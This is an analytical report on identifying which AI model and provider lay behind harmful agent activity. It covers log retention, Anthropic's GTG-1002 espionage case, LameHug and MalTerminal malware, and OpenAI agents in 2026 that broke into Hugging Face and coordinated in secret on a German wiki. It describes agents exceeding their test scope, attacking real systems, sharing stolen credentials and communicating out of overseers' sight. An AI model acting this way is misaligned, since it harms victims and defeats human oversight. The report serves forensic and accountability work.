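| Anthropic, sessions that its safety systems flag | Up to 2 years, even under a zero-retention contract |

The last row means that evidence often survives only if an automated system flagged the activity at the time. A model that accidentally deletes a customer's folder during routine work may not trigger a flag, so the provider could lose the record within days, though it could keep the record of an obvious attack for two years.

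Claude's records may also be with another company. Amazon processes the data when Claude runs on Amazon Bedrock, and Google does so for the version of Claude it manages, so the hospital would have to ask whichever company ran the service.

A provider still has some records of a customer with a zero-retention contract. OpenAI's terms distinguish customers' content from account data, billing information and usage statistics. Depending on how much detail OpenAI keeps, the non-content records might show that an account was active at 03:00, but not what its agent was doing.

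Missing records also make a search that finds nothing weaker evidence that the provider wasn't involved. Suppose investigators think there is a 50% chance that a certain provider served the intruder, and 70% of its comparable sessions are still searchable. If the search finds nothing, the likelihood ratio is 0.3, which lowers the probability to 23%. If the request arrives so late that only 5% of sessions remain, the ratio is 0.95 and the probability falls only to 49%. The hospital should therefore ask the provider to preserve its records before the hospital finishes its own investigation.

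### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

A provider can also use its own records to look for victims. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code to break into other organisations. The group had disguised its work as legitimate security testing, but the sustained activity eventually triggered detection. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) calls the group GTG-1002 and describes a ten-day investigation in which Anthropic closed accounts and alerted affected organisations.

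| Claim | Evidence in the report | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| The group used Claude | Anthropic's records of its own service | Very little without the records |
| It targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a handful | Anthropic says it validated the successful intrusions | Nothing directly, because the report names no victims |
| AI did 80–90% of the tactical work independently | Request rates, activity patterns and the amount of data going in and out | Neither the data nor the method of counting |
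| The Chinese state sponsored the group | None published | Nothing |

Anthropic is in a good position to know that the group used Claude, because its service answered the calls. The figure of 80–90% is harder to interpret. A person could not direct each operation at a rate of several per second, but one human approval could start thousands of operations.

The report's examples suggest that the human share of the work depends heavily on how it is measured. In one, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the next step. In another, Claude worked for two to six hours and the person for five to 20 minutes. If longer work periods had longer reviews, people contributed about 3% to 5% of the working time, well below the 10–20% of "total effort" that Anthropic estimates. The human share could be much larger if investigators counted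 important decisions instead.

A provider's records show what the model wrote, which may differ from what happened. Claude sometimes wrote that it had obtained credentials that didn't work, or presented public information as an important discovery. The provider therefore needs the victim's logs to confirm a theft.

The report doesn't name the version of Claude. Anthropic presumably knows which version it was, but another company that wanted to check for the same weakness couldn't find out from the report. Anthropic also acknowledges that it could see only the group's use of Claude, so the group may have used other models.

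### What later threat reports add

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) includes a case that began with a tip about propaganda in the Central African Republic. The tip came from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group. Anthropic traced the propaganda to an account that was producing material for a local radio station. The project's reporting also independently confirmed who was involved, which makes this identification stronger than one based on Anthropic's records alone.

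In another case, Anthropic matched a post on the X account of Sputnik Africa, a Russian state outlet, word for word with text Claude had written. A long exact match is very strong evidence, but editing the text can easily remove the match. For the related Moldovan operation, Anthropic shows one exact match on Telegram and says it observed no others, although headlines with small changes appeared elsewhere. Anthropic couldn't determine how much of the outlets' output came from Claude.

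The September report gives outsiders more to check than the one on GTG-1002. It lists internet domains, network addresses and social media accounts and, according to an Associated Press story carried by WDBO, includes snippets of malicious code and prompts. One case involves about 70 fake news sites that share a technical identifier. Another researcher could use the identifier to confirm that the sites are connected, but would need Anthropic's records to confirm that Claude wrote the articles.

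These are also cases that Anthropic chose to publish. In a separate analysis, Anthropic counted 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It found them through automated safeguards and its own investigations, so the total can't show how many similar accounts it missed.

OpenAI has also reported operations that appeared to use more than one model, so its records would cover only part of their activity. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an influence operation, probably Russian, that used ChatGPT to write instructions for making videos, apparently for use with other models. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (February 2026) reports that a Chinese influence operator also used more than one model.

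Google can sometimes examine both an attacker's use of its model and the evidence left on a victim's systems. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) draws on activity in Gemini and on the work of Mandiant, the Google business that investigates break-ins for victims. If Mandiant recovered a script from a victim's server, Google could in principle search Gemini's records for it, subject to its retention rules and its duties to both the Gemini customer and the victim.

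Some claims in these reports don't come from a matched record. For example, Google says it "believes" an attacker used AI to develop an exploit for a previously unknown software flaw. Investigators should give that less weight than a statement that Gemini produced the code in a particular session.

### Malware that contains its model's name

Sometimes evidence that the provider would normally hold is already on the victim's computer. In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency team, CERT-UA, disclosed LameHug, malware that arrived in emails from a compromised account. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *MITRE* (2025), the program contained task descriptions in ordinary language, which it sent through Hugging Face's API to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba. It then ran the commands the model returned.

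LameHug's code had to specify which model it wanted and where to send its requests, but only the service's records could confirm which model answered.

Google Cloud calls LameHug PROMPTSTEAL and says that APT28, a hacking group backed by the Russian government, was using it in June 2025. A researcher at MITRE, an American research organisation, described LameHug as "fairly primitive" because people had scripted the whole attack and the model handled only small steps. A more capable agent running on the victim's machine would still need a way to reach its model, so it could leave the same kind of evidence.

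Programs like this often contain an API key, a secret code that the provider uses to identify which account to charge. SentinelLABS's *Prompts as Code & Embedded Keys* (2025) describes searching for malware by looking for such keys and for prompts written into the code. Some providers' keys have a recognisable format, so investigators can identify the provider from a key without knowing whose account it is. The provider can then look up the account and cancel the key, which may stop every copy of the program that depends on that key.

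SentinelLABS's *LLM-Enabled Malware In the Wild* describes a search of a year of files on VirusTotal, a service where people upload suspicious files for checking. The search found more than 7,000 files containing over 6,000 different keys. According to Security Affairs' *Researchers expose MalTerminal, an LLM-enabled malware pioneer*, most were harmless programs whose developers had left a key in by mistake. A key alone was therefore weak evidence of malware, so the researchers also extracted the prompts and used a language model to judge whether each prompt had a malicious purpose.

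Their search uncovered MalTerminal, which used OpenAI's GPT-4 to write either ransomware or code that would give an attacker remote control. It may be the earliest known malware of this kind. But The Hacker News (2025) reports no evidence that anyone used it in a real attack, and it could have been a demonstration or a tool for authorised security tests.

A connection to what looks like a model service doesn't prove that a model chose any of a program's actions. Akamai, an internet security company, investigated a program that appeared to be calling a model and found that the program was disguising its own communications as API requests.

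The hospital has no such program to examine. But if the police obtained the machine that ran the intruder's harness, they might find the key, the model name and the provider's address in its settings.

### Where the records end

LameHug's operators could have run the same Qwen model on a machine they owned or rented. The code might still have named the model, but it would have pointed to that machine, and no model provider would have held the prompts. Investigators might have learned who rented the machine or recovered a trace from its disk. If the operators owned the machine and had wiped the disk, investigators might have had nothing left to search.

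The account behind an attack can also belong to another victim, whose key was stolen. Anthropic describes criminals who stole an AI key during a break-in and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A political hacker ran a campaign for a month on stolen keys and mixed the traffic with the owners' own. In such cases, a search would correctly identify the model but make the key's owner look responsible. The provider could check for calls from unfamiliar network addresses before anyone accused the owner.

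Intezer's *How attackers are gaining access to LLM inference* points out that payment leaves a trail, which attackers avoid by finding free, stolen or poorly protected access. A provider may then have a complete record of a session but no name that helps identify the user.

When a reseller passes requests to another company's model, that company's records may not identify the reseller's customer. Anthropic's September report says that Moonshot, the developer of Kimi, sent almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days, using a network of 5,380 fraudulent accounts. If one of those requests had come from a harmful agent, the deployer's log would have listed Kimi as the model, while Anthropic's records would have shown a request to Claude from a fraudulent account. Moonshot would have been the company able to connect the two records. Anthropic competes with Moonshot, and outsiders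 can't check these figures without records from one of the two companies.

Anthropic found a reseller that advertised Claude but sent customers' requests to another model. Anthropic's records would not include those requests, even if the deployer believed the agent was using Claude.

A provider in another country may have the right records but refuse to search them, or may have no legal duty to answer a foreign hospital. A formal request through the courts could also take longer than a 30-day retention period. Investigators might still identify the model from the malware's code, but they couldn't identify the account.

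### The cost of keeping more

Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has required 30-day data retention for its most capable models, even for customers with zero-retention contracts. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* argues that some misuse is visible only across many requests. Someone might try hundreds of versions of a forbidden question, or divide an espionage campaign into tasks that look harmless separately. GTG-1002 supports this argument, because its operators gave Claude small tasks that each seemed legitimate on its own.

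Anthropic says that its staff can't read the retained conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can do so in limited circumstances, such as when an automated system flags possible harm, and a tamper-proof log records each access. These controls reduce the risk of casual snooping, but Anthropic could still face a legal demand for the conversations or a breach that exposes a month of sensitive prompts.

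OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) argues that forced retention conflicts with many organisations' security duties and promises to the people they serve. A hospital that uses AI to summarise patient notes could reasonably object on these grounds, even though it would want a provider's records after a break-in.

OpenAI's alternative, Private Safety Processing, looks for patterns across requests without letting OpenAI's staff read them. The content stays in storage the customer controls, or in OpenAI's storage, encrypted with keys the customer holds. OpenAI receives only the category and severity of an alert unless the customer chooses to share more.

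This could detect misuse as it happens, but it would be less help to a victim who reports a break-in later. OpenAI couldn't search the content for the hospital's file names without the customer's cooperation. The customer would have good reason to cooperate if its key had been stolen, but not if it had planned the break-in.

The two companies' positions are closer than this disagreement suggests. OpenAI reserves the right to end zero retention for particular customers on particular models after written notice. Under one arrangement, it keeps their content in encrypted logs that its staff generally can't read. Under another, meant for severe risks, it may keep and manually review content that its classifiers flag.

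Keeping records longer also affects people who never agreed to it. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed their customers' requests to Claude, and that some contained private data, including surveillance footage of one person and working credentials for a Russian government database. It says the customers probably didn't know where their data was going. Anthropic's records exposed these customers' secrets, but they also revealed that somebody was tracking the person in the footage.

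A provider could reduce the privacy risk by encoding each tool call with a secret key, storing the code with the time, account and model version, and deleting the original text. If the hospital later supplied an exact command, the provider could compute its code and look for a match. The records wouldn't be anonymous, because the provider could still guess short, common commands. Developers also couldn't use them to reproduce a fault, because they would have no prompt to replay.

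## How the agents in the incidents of 2026 were identified

In July 2026, the model-sharing platform Hugging Face needed to identify an intruder. It had a log of over 17,000 events, far more evidence than the hospital has, but it couldn't name the model. OpenAI, which had been investigating a different problem, identified it. In September, outside researchers needed to work out whose agents had written thousands of messages they had found on a German wiki.

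### What Hugging Face knew on 16 July

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, describes an intrusion the company detected earlier that week. Its staff first tried to analyse the intrusion log with commercial AI models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish a victim studying attack commands from an attacker writing them. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on the company's own machines and finished in hours an analysis that would usually have taken them days.

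| Question | Hugging Face's answer on 16 July | OpenAI's later account |
|---|---|---|
| Was it a person or an AI? | An autonomous agent system, from start to finish | AI agents |
| Which harness? | Apparently one based on a harness for security research | Agents set up to take a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym |
| Which model? | Unknown, either a jailbroken hosted model or an unrestricted open-weight one | GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model |
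| Who was the deployer? | Not named | OpenAI |

Hugging Face's guess about the harness was close, but both of its suggestions about the model were wrong. Both involved an outsider misusing somebody's model, when in fact a developer was testing its own models with their safeguards reduced. Hugging Face probably didn't mean these as the only two possibilities, but an investigator who treated them that way would have given the true explanation a probability of zero, which no later evidence can raise under Bayes' rule.

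Hugging Face later published a fuller reconstruction, covering about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that investigators recovered these actions from the agent's own logs, which were on a computing service it had used, and compared them with Hugging Face's records. Few victims get that kind of evidence, which is closer to a deployer's trace than to a server log.

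Some of the recovered actions submitted answers to an evaluation, which an ordinary thief would have no reason to do. This strongly suggested that the intruder was a model being evaluated. The reconstruction came out on 27 July, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. OpenAI had come forward six days earlier, and it isn't clear whether anyone at Hugging Face had reached that conclusion by then.

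### How the two companies found they had the same case

OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, the day after the notice, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. It wrote as a customer to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates the contact to 16 July, based on a talk OpenAI gave in August. OpenAI already had the records needed to answer Hugging Face's question but had not yet connected them with the intrusion.

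On 19 July, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity on its own research systems. Staff traced the activity to a run of ExploitGym, but nothing at that point linked it to Hugging Face. The alert had been set off by agents acting against OpenAI's own systems, separately from the Hugging Face intrusion. OpenAI found the connection to the intrusion while investigating that activity.

The investigation led to an account at another company, which OpenAI calls Organization 1, where the agents had been storing files. The files included Hugging Face credentials. On 20 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face to have them cancelled, and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two while responding to an intrusion into its own systems.

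OpenAI says only that this match made it possible that the companies were investigating the same incident. That caution was reasonable, because the agents had found some Hugging Face credentials exposed on the public internet, where a second intruder could have found them too. If the two replaced credentials were among those, the match would be weaker evidence of a single incident.

Hugging Face then reported that its own investigation had found two more matches, the same Organization 1 account and the network name of the OpenAI server that the agents had used. The account is fairly good evidence, although its login details had been exposed publicly. The server name is better evidence, because an unrelated intruder would have had little reason to use a server that OpenAI ran for internal research.

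The server name in Hugging Face's evidence therefore pointed to OpenAI. If someone had recognised this earlier, Hugging Face could have contacted OpenAI with a specific question, and OpenAI could have searched its records before the alert of 19 July. OpenAI's account doesn't give the date Hugging Face found the server name, so the time this would have saved is unknown.

The agents entered Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July. They were linked to OpenAI privately nine days later, and publicly on 21 July, when OpenAI announced its involvement. OpenAI's staff had traced suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym evaluation as early as 27 June and decided that the run didn't need to stop. At that time, there was no victim to connect the activity with.

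### Which model did what

OpenAI's first announcement named GPT-5.6 Sol and an "even more capable pre-release model", according to Engadget's *Rogue OpenAI agents took over a German coding forum*. In August, OpenAI described the second model as an internal research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, and said it had been the main driver of the incident. According to the technical report, OpenAI never intended to release that model.

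Dubach reports that OpenAI later ruled out Astra, the flagship model it launched in September. The word "pre-release" could easily have led readers to suspect it. The technical report mentions a model from Astra's family, which it describes as a distinct model with different later training and places in the separate activity against OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. "An unreleased OpenAI model" could therefore mean either of two models, only one of which drove the Hugging Face intrusion.

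| Model | Actions that OpenAI attributes to it |
|---|---|
| Internal research model | The main chain of the intrusion, including reading files on production machines, retrieving private data, and reaching cloud accounts, code repositories and the company's messaging platform |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Checking exposed credentials, creating a repository, running code on a production machine, copying a few rows from a private dataset, and reading ten protected rows from another dataset |

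Hugging Face would have struggled to separate the agents by model using only its own logs. One GPT-5.6 agent repeated a technique that agents running the research model had already used. Another used a credential from a message board that the agents shared. When agents copy each other's methods, their traces become more alike, even if they run different models. OpenAI could separate them because it knew which model each agent was running.

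OpenAI also had a commercial reason to prefer this division of blame, because customers were using GPT-5.6 Sol and nobody outside the company was using the research model. Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, could check parts of the account. METR (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on the board and that about 700 of them later took part in the attack. Redwood Research says OpenAI gave it more than a thousand unredacted transcripts from experiments that had launched tens of thousands of agents on several models.

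The reviewers still depended on OpenAI for their evidence. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI set the terms of the review, limited it to roughly the week around the breach, and gave the reviewers only a few days at its offices. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that such groups have to stay on good terms with a company to keep their access. The review makes it less likely that OpenAI invented the basic story, but it provides weaker assurance about anything outside that week, including how OpenAI's staff had handled earlier warnings.

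### A label that pointed to the wrong people

Hugging Face also had to correct what it had published about third parties. On the way to its systems, the agents had used an application hosted by Modal, a cloud computing company. The application was named CyberGym, which is also the name of a published set of cybersecurity tests.

According to Dubach, Hugging Face explained in its correction of 30 July that an unknown third party had set up this application and given it that name. The application had a feature that the original CyberGym software lacks. Hugging Face also said that ExploitGym's maintainers and their computers had played no part in OpenAI's test. Modal said that nobody had compromised its platform.

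The name on a piece of software can show what somebody copied or wanted to imitate, but not who was running it. Readers who missed this distinction could have blamed a public test's maintainers for an intrusion that the maintainers had nothing to do with. Modal would presumably know which customer owned the application, just as a model provider knows which account made a call.

### Thousands of messages on a German wiki

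The second case began with researchers looking for agents rather than a victim reporting an attack. *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (Von Arx, Byrd and colleagues, 4 September 2026) described about 18,000 posts by AI agents, most of them on DSE wiki, an old German-language site for programmers. People had edited the site only 20 times in the previous decade. The agents used it to share answers and coordinate their work on timed research questions.

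The Hugging Face case prompted the search. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, describes how the researchers asked the Kimi K3 model to suggest kinds of website that agents might be able to write to, and its list included old wikis. A human moderator had noticed some of the posts on 2 June and cleaned them up as spam, so the evidence had been public for about three months before anyone looked into its source.

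The researchers attributed the posts to OpenAI based on what the agents had written and the wiki's logs. They had no access to the agents' instructions or reasoning, or to any company's records.

#### The agents' names

About half of the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher" and "OAIResearchMar26". The names alone are weak evidence because anyone could edit the wiki under any name, and Von Arx and colleagues also found agents posing as the site's moderators. Other developers' models often call themselves OpenAI's, so an agent that picked its own username could have been sincerely mistaken about its developer.

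The names are somewhat more informative as a group. A single confused model might produce "OpenAI" repeatedly, but "OAIResearchMar26" looks like an internal label for a project or a date. A model could still have invented it, since models are good at producing plausible labels.

#### Network addresses

eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* reports that 98.5% of the suspected edits came from addresses belonging to Microsoft Azure, a cloud service that OpenAI sometimes uses. So do a great many other companies. The addresses make Google a less likely source, because it has its own cloud, but they do little to separate OpenAI from Azure's other customers.

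The researchers also found related traffic from ChatGPT-User, the service that fetches web pages for ChatGPT. This traffic is evidence that an OpenAI product was involved, but it doesn't show that OpenAI itself deployed the agent, because any customer can cause such a visit by asking ChatGPT about a page.

#### The questions

The agents were usually answering a series of five questions under time limits. In one example, they believed they had 15 minutes and 44 seconds for the first question, followed by a break of 43 minutes and 30 seconds. The questions covered topics like wages and health statistics, and the agents didn't know what the next one would be.

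This looks like a developer training or testing a model, because few customers would impose a schedule like that on an agent doing useful work. But every large developer runs such tests, so the content is much more useful for identifying the kind of deployer than the particular company.

#### Visits from OpenAI

The best evidence was the timing of some visits to the wiki. Addresses that the researchers associated with OpenAI first appeared in its logs on 21 June. The agents had made edits on 26 of the previous 30 days, but they stopped on 22 June. On 26 June, 33 OpenAI-related addresses visited the site. Von Arx and colleagues concluded that OpenAI had found the posts and shut the agents down.

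OpenAI's staff might also have visited if another company's agents had been using its name, but they couldn't have switched those agents off. Suppose OpenAI had an even chance of stopping its own agents within a day of finding the posts, and unrelated agents had a 1 in 30 chance of stopping on that day. The likelihood ratio would be 15 in favour of the agents being OpenAI's. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the timing is stronger evidence than a username.

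The agents might have left because the moderator was deleting pages in the same week, although they had responded to earlier deletions by making backup copies. Agents returned on 1 and 2 July with posts on a different topic, so if OpenAI did intervene in June, it evidently didn't stop every agent that could reach the site.

### Could somebody have imitated OpenAI's agents?

An imitator could have chosen the names, rented machines on Azure and written questions that looked like a developer's test. Anyone who faked one of these clues would probably fake the others, so investigators shouldn't multiply their likelihood ratios as if the clues were independent.

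Faking the visits would have been harder. The wiki publishes its visitors' addresses, so an imitator could have watched for OpenAI's staff and stopped posting the next day. But the imitator would also have had to make thousands of posts on a site that almost nobody read and say nothing about them for more than two months, even though a hoaxer who wanted to embarrass OpenAI would have wanted the posts to be found.

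Mistaken identity was a more realistic alternative than deliberate framing. Another developer could have been testing a model that had learned to identify itself as an OpenAI model. The names, the Azure addresses and the test questions would all fit that explanation. Only the visits and the sudden stop are strong evidence against it.

Journalists also had human sources. Seetharaman and Satter's *Exclusive-OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* cites two people familiar with the matter who told Reuters that OpenAI officials had known about the incident for weeks. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company couldn't respond meaningfully to a report it hadn't seen.

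The next day, OpenAI confirmed that the agents were its own, as the researchers had thought. Its statement, which Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reproduces in full, referred to the "wiki incident," where "our agents wrote to several internet sites". The researchers also believed that these agents were separate from the ones that attacked Hugging Face, and OpenAI's spokesperson had told Reuters the same.

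The statement doesn't name a model, so the public knows that OpenAI was the deployer but not which version wrote the posts or whether customers can use it. Nolan reports that the European Commission confirmed on 7 September that it had received an incident report from OpenAI, but didn't disclose when it received it. If that report follows the Commission's Code of Practice, it should identify the version.

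It also isn't clear how long OpenAI took to identify the agents. The visits on 21 June suggest that somebody at the company knew four weeks after the agents' first successful post on 24 May. Reuters' sources said only that officials had learned of it weeks before September, and OpenAI's statement gave no date. The researchers' report was published 103 days after that first post, and the confirmation came a day later.

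### From one wiki to other sites

Other volunteers soon found traces of what seemed to be the same agents elsewhere. Fortune (2026) reported 12 more websites by 9 September, and Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reported that new finds were still coming in a day later. The investigators who spoke to Reuters gave different counts, all above ten. Reuters couldn't verify each claim.

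Investigators mostly identified the agents by matching activity on other sites with activity on the wiki. Some looked for identical strings of data posted at about the same time, and others for similar usernames or the same obscure questions, such as ones about cancer rates in Iowa. In some cases they also traced the activity to Azure addresses.

A long string that appears in two posts is strong evidence that they have a common source, unless the string was already public. A shared interest in Iowa's cancer rates is much weaker evidence, because students and health researchers have that interest too. These matches only connect a new site to the wiki, and the link from the wiki to OpenAI comes from OpenAI's statement.

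Dates became more important after 4 September because Von Arx and colleagues had published the posts, so anyone could now copy an agent's username or a distinctive string onto another site. A match in a page archived in June would be hard to fake, but one in a page that first appeared in October could be a prank.

OpenAI's statement came before most of these finds. Apart from the wiki incident, it didn't name the "several internet sites", so it doesn't confirm any particular site on the volunteers' lists.

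### Asymmetric Security's 48 hours

At the end of September, a team from Asymmetric Security spent 48 hours searching public data for further evidence. *Rogue Agents Investigation* (Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues, 2026) examined reported activity by OpenAI's agents between March and September, aimed at the Australian government and other organisations. The team found requests to websites including those of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the Securities and Exchange Commission, the International Energy Agency and the Mayo Clinic.

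The requests seemed to come from agents doing research. Many were for health and prescription figures from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare (AIHW). On 21 June, an account called ResearchHelperY posted on a wiki asking for the same kind of AIHW figures, which links the requests to the earlier case. The agents had also reached test versions of some websites, including the AIHW's. As far as the team knew, the data the agents obtained there was already public.

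The study is better evidence of what the agents did than of who ran them. Majid and colleagues started from reports that the agents were OpenAI's and didn't set out to test that claim against alternatives. The overlap with the wiki supports the claim for the AIHW searches in June, but the evidence is weaker for earlier activity. For example, an archive captured one request to a test system of UNCTAD, the United Nations trade body, on 23 April, a month before the agents' first successful post on DSE wiki.

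The agents had also sent many requests through public web services. A target's log would then record the service's address instead of the agent's, so the target would have to ask the service who had used it. The team could reconstruct the activity only because some of these services publish records of what they fetch. Other records had been erased or were inaccessible, so the team couldn't rule out that the agents had obtained sensitive data. In several of the more worrying cases, it found evidence of attempts but not of success.

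Before the study came out, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had probed US government sites, according to a September report by the Associated Press. The disclosure makes the attribution more credible for the American agencies in the study, but it doesn't confirm every request that the team found.

### How long each identification took

The table covers cases made public by 1 October 2026. It includes Anthropic's disclosure on 30 July, reported by Anadolu Agency, that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. The entries for the Medicare and Gemini cases are blank because the dates of those cases don't show how anyone identified the agents.

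| Incident | When it happened | When somebody identified the source | Who identified it | Decisive signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July, public on 21 July | OpenAI and Hugging Face together | Matching credentials, storage account and server name |
| Posts on DSE wiki | 24 May to 2 July | Possibly 21 June inside OpenAI, public on 4 September | Von Arx and colleagues, confirmed by OpenAI on 5 September | Visits from OpenAI just before the posts stopped, then OpenAI's statement |
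| Traces on more than ten other sites | Around the time of the wiki posts | From 4 September | Volunteer researchers | Strings, usernames and questions that matched the wiki |
| Requests to Australian and other sites | March to September | Before the study of 1 October | Earlier reports, which Majid and colleagues took as their starting point | Overlap with the wiki's research questions |
| Access to a Medicare portal | June | By 10 September, when the government learned of it | – | – |
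| Breaches during Anthropic's tests | From April | By 30 July | Anthropic | Anthropic's own disclosure |
| Google's Gemini case | May | Confirmed in September | – | – |

The dates in the third column aren't directly comparable. Hugging Face and OpenAI have published enough to distinguish the date of private discovery from the date of the announcement. For Anthropic's tests, 30 July is only the date of disclosure, and the company may have known for some time. The disclosure date is the one that matters to a victim, because until then it can't ask the right company for records.

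The difference between ten days for Hugging Face and 103 days for the wiki is probably due more to the victims than to the evidence. Hugging Face had a security team, suffered a serious breach and published a notice that OpenAI's staff read, whereas the wiki's moderator saw the activity as spam.

### Why fingerprints and watermarks didn't decide these cases

The agents' behaviour helped investigators recognise that they were AI, and matching text helped connect one website with another. Investigators learned that the company was OpenAI from shared credentials, network records and, in the end, OpenAI itself. Neither the Hugging Face link nor the wiki attribution depended on a fingerprint or a watermark.

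Hugging Face had enough data for a behavioural classifier, since the one in the browsing experiments needed only about 100 events. But outsiders had no samples of the research model, and GPT-5.6 Sol was running without the system prompts and safeguards that customers get. Agents were also copying each other's techniques.

At best, a classifier might have found a resemblance to the GPT family. That evidence would have been far too weak to support an accusation, but it could have justified calling OpenAI, which was all Hugging Face needed in this case.

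The wiki posts were more promising because they contained thousands of passages of prose. They dated from May and June, before OpenAI announced its text watermark in October, so investigators had no publicly known OpenAI watermark to look for. They could have compared the wording with samples from known models, as White and colleagues did with chatbots, and other researchers still could because the posts are public. It would be an unusually good test, because OpenAI has confirmed that the agents were its own but hasn't published the model version.

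### The cases that nobody has solved

A list of identified agents omits those nobody has identified, and *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a collection based mainly on public reports, is similarly incomplete. It includes 21 incidents from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post, and in all of these the developer knew from the start which model was involved. The collection warns that it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies didn't report or didn't catch.

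This also distorts the times in the table. Suppose investigators take on ten intrusions and solve four, after 5, 10, 30 and 100 days. The median for the solved cases is 20 days. If the other six are still open after 200 days, the median for all ten is more than 200 days. Someone who looked only at the solved cases would conclude that identification usually takes about three weeks.

In the Hugging Face and wiki cases, it also helped that OpenAI held nearly all the records, because it had developed the models, was running them and had set the agents to work. Investigators can't count on one company holding so much. If the hospital's intruder was using a downloaded copy of Kimi K2.5 on a private machine, no company could compare its records with the hospital's and discover that two of the passwords matched.
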